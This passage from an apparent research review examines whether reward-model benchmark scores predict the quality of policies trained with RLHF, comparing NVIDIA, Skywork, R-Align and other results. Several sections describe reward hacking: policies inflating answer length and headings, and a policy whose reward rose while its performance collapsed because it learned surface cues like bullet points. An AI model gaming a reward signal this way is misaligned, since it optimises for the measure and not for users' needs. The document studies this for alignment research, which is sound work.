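| Multilingual | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 2,946 |

The multilingual model had the highest RM-Bench score because it was less swayed by response length, but it produced the weakest of the three trained policies. The older two-stage model scored below chance on RM-Bench's hard setting, yet its policy scored 10.9 points higher on Arena Hard than the multilingual model's. The English model had the highest JudgeBench score (73.7) and produced the best policy, but the multilingual model outscored the two-stage model on JudgeBench despite producing a worse policy.

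This result is weaker evidence against RM-Bench than it appears, because the policies differed in their training prompts as well as their reward models. NVIDIA trained each policy on the prompts from its reward model's training set. The multilingual reward model's policy was therefore trained on prompts in 13 languages, but the tests were mostly in English. Training all three policies on the same prompts would have removed this difference.

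Training with the English reward model also made the answers 3.4 times as long and raised the average number of headings from 0.6 to 9. In that reward model's training data, the preferred answers were only 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones, so reinforcement learning greatly amplified a mild preference for longer answers.

One prompt was to write a folk tune in ABC notation, which represents music as text. The English model's policy produced a guide to the notation, a tune, a line-by-line explanation, software recommendations and tips for composing. The multilingual model's policy produced a tune and a short explanation. Wang and colleagues think beginners may welcome the extra material and others can skip it, but acknowledge that some of it may not be useful.

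### Did the judges just like longer answers?

Language models that act as judges often favour long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 has a length correction. *HelpSteer3-Preference* replaced AlpacaEval 2 with WildBench, on the grounds that AlpacaEval 2's prompts had become too easy. It gives no length-corrected scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the English model's lead is due to quality rather than length.

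The other two policies suggest that length explains only part of the gains. The older model's policy gained 18.3 points on Arena Hard with answers just 18% longer, although it used twice as much bold text. The multilingual model's policy gained 7.4 points with slightly shorter answers, so length can't have produced that gain. The English model's policy gained 6.3 points more than the older model's, and its answers were almost three times as long. A length-corrected comparison, or one with human judges, could easily reverse that order.

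If the judge and the reward model both score longer responses higher, adding data that corrects this bias in the reward model will lower the policy's measured score, even when users would prefer the new policy. The same can happen when a second reward model judges the policy, as in SMORM's reward-hacking tests.

Some developers now penalize long answers directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe, uses a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with a penalty that grows with answer length. Its developers also considered HelpSteer3 as a source of prompts. The reward model separated HelpSteer3's preferred and rejected answers by the widest margin of any dataset they examined. But during training it had trouble scoring the policy's new answers to those prompts consistently, and the developers used prompts from HH-RLHF instead.

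### Accuracy predicts best-of-n better than PPO

Malik and colleagues ran the largest test of whether benchmark scores predict results. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction-following. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. That is a high correlation, but picking the best of 16 answers is much the same task as picking the best of four, which is mostly what the benchmark tests.

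They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about the same result, close to the 60.3 average of a comparable DPO policy.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse when used to train a policy. These models had either started from a different model lineage than the policy or been trained on different prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a good reward model's training recipe on their own base model instead of downloading the top model on a leaderboard.

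NVIDIA's results are loosely consistent with this. REINFORCE with the two-stage reward model raised the Arena Hard score of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the reward model's base, from 55.7 to 85.0. With the same reward model, the stronger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rose from 62.4 to only 80.7, though the two runs may also have differed in other settings.

Liu and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They trained two policies with each of four Skywork reward models and averaged four scores from language-model judges:

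| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Older, Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Older, Gemma-2-27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, Qwen3-4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Ranking the reward models by their average score on seven benchmarks gives the same order as ranking the policies trained with them, for both sets of policies. RewardBench scores alone would have swapped the middle two. Lineage mattered less than in Malik and colleagues' experiments, since the Qwen-based reward model improved the Llama policy by 5 points while the older Llama-based one made it slightly worse.

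Four reward models from one developer are a small sample, and without answer lengths we cannot rule out a shared preference for long answers. The training prompts also came from Skywork's own pool of preference data, which may have favoured the V2 models. Still, large improvements across many benchmarks do seem to produce better trained language models. Nearly all the gains from combining datasets are much smaller than the 14.6-point gap between the second and fourth reward models here.

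### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Two reward models with nearly identical scores can have opposite effects on a policy. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. The models scored 74.1 and 74.7 respectively on HelpSteer3, 87.9 and 88.5 on pairs from RewardBench 2, and 65.2 and 65.1 on a benchmark of human preferences. The researchers then used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

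They attribute this to RRM-32B more often reaching the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic answer because it used bullet points. On HelpSteer3, this happened in 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to write unsympathetic answers with bullet points.

Lai and colleagues found that training a reward model on verdicts alone made the mismatch worse. The training raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's RewardBench 2 score from 82.7 to 89.2, but the policy's average score fell from 58.1 to 57.6. The policy doubled the starting model's score on a newer version of Arena Hard, from 26.5 to 53.1, while its score on a mathematics competition dropped from 67.6 to 58.3. When they also required the judge's reasons to match a reference, the policy's average rose to 59.7 and its mathematics score to 64.2.

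Across their reward models, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's average score. The correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if the reason was also right. But the analysis appears to include only about seven reward models, most of them within 4 points of each other on HelpSteer3. With so few models, a correlation of 0.37 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. In addition, Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and graded whether the models' reasons matched them.

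*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for the preferences of individual users, has similar limits. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two rival benchmarks. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, which would be too few to distinguish any of the correlations from zero.

### Reward models that share training data

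Reward models with different benchmark scores can also train policies that perform about equally well. *PoEM* (2026) used reward models of several sizes from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, all trained on the same preference data. The largest scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, and two smaller ones scored about 75. The two smaller models produced policies that earned as much reward from the largest model as a policy trained on that model directly.

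The result was measured with the largest reward model's scores, which would not reveal a weakness shared by its whole family. But the result is consistent with how the reward models scored individual answers. For answers to the same prompt, the best single smaller model explained 84% of the variation in the largest model's scores, compared with 43% for the best model from outside the family. The reward models' training data seems to have mattered more to the policy than the 9-point difference in their benchmark scores.

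A more direct approach is to measure the reward model on the policy's own answers during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this with questions that have known answers, checking 25,600 answers in each run. Its reward estimated the chance that an answer was correct with an average error of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for a standard judge on the same base model. The reward never overestimated the policy's average accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking over 100 training steps.

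Even so, the improvement in the reward carried over only partly to the policy. For some groups of answers, neither reward gave the policy much to learn from, because training in methods like REINFORCE depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. If all the answers are equally good or equally bad, a more accurate reward model doesn't help.
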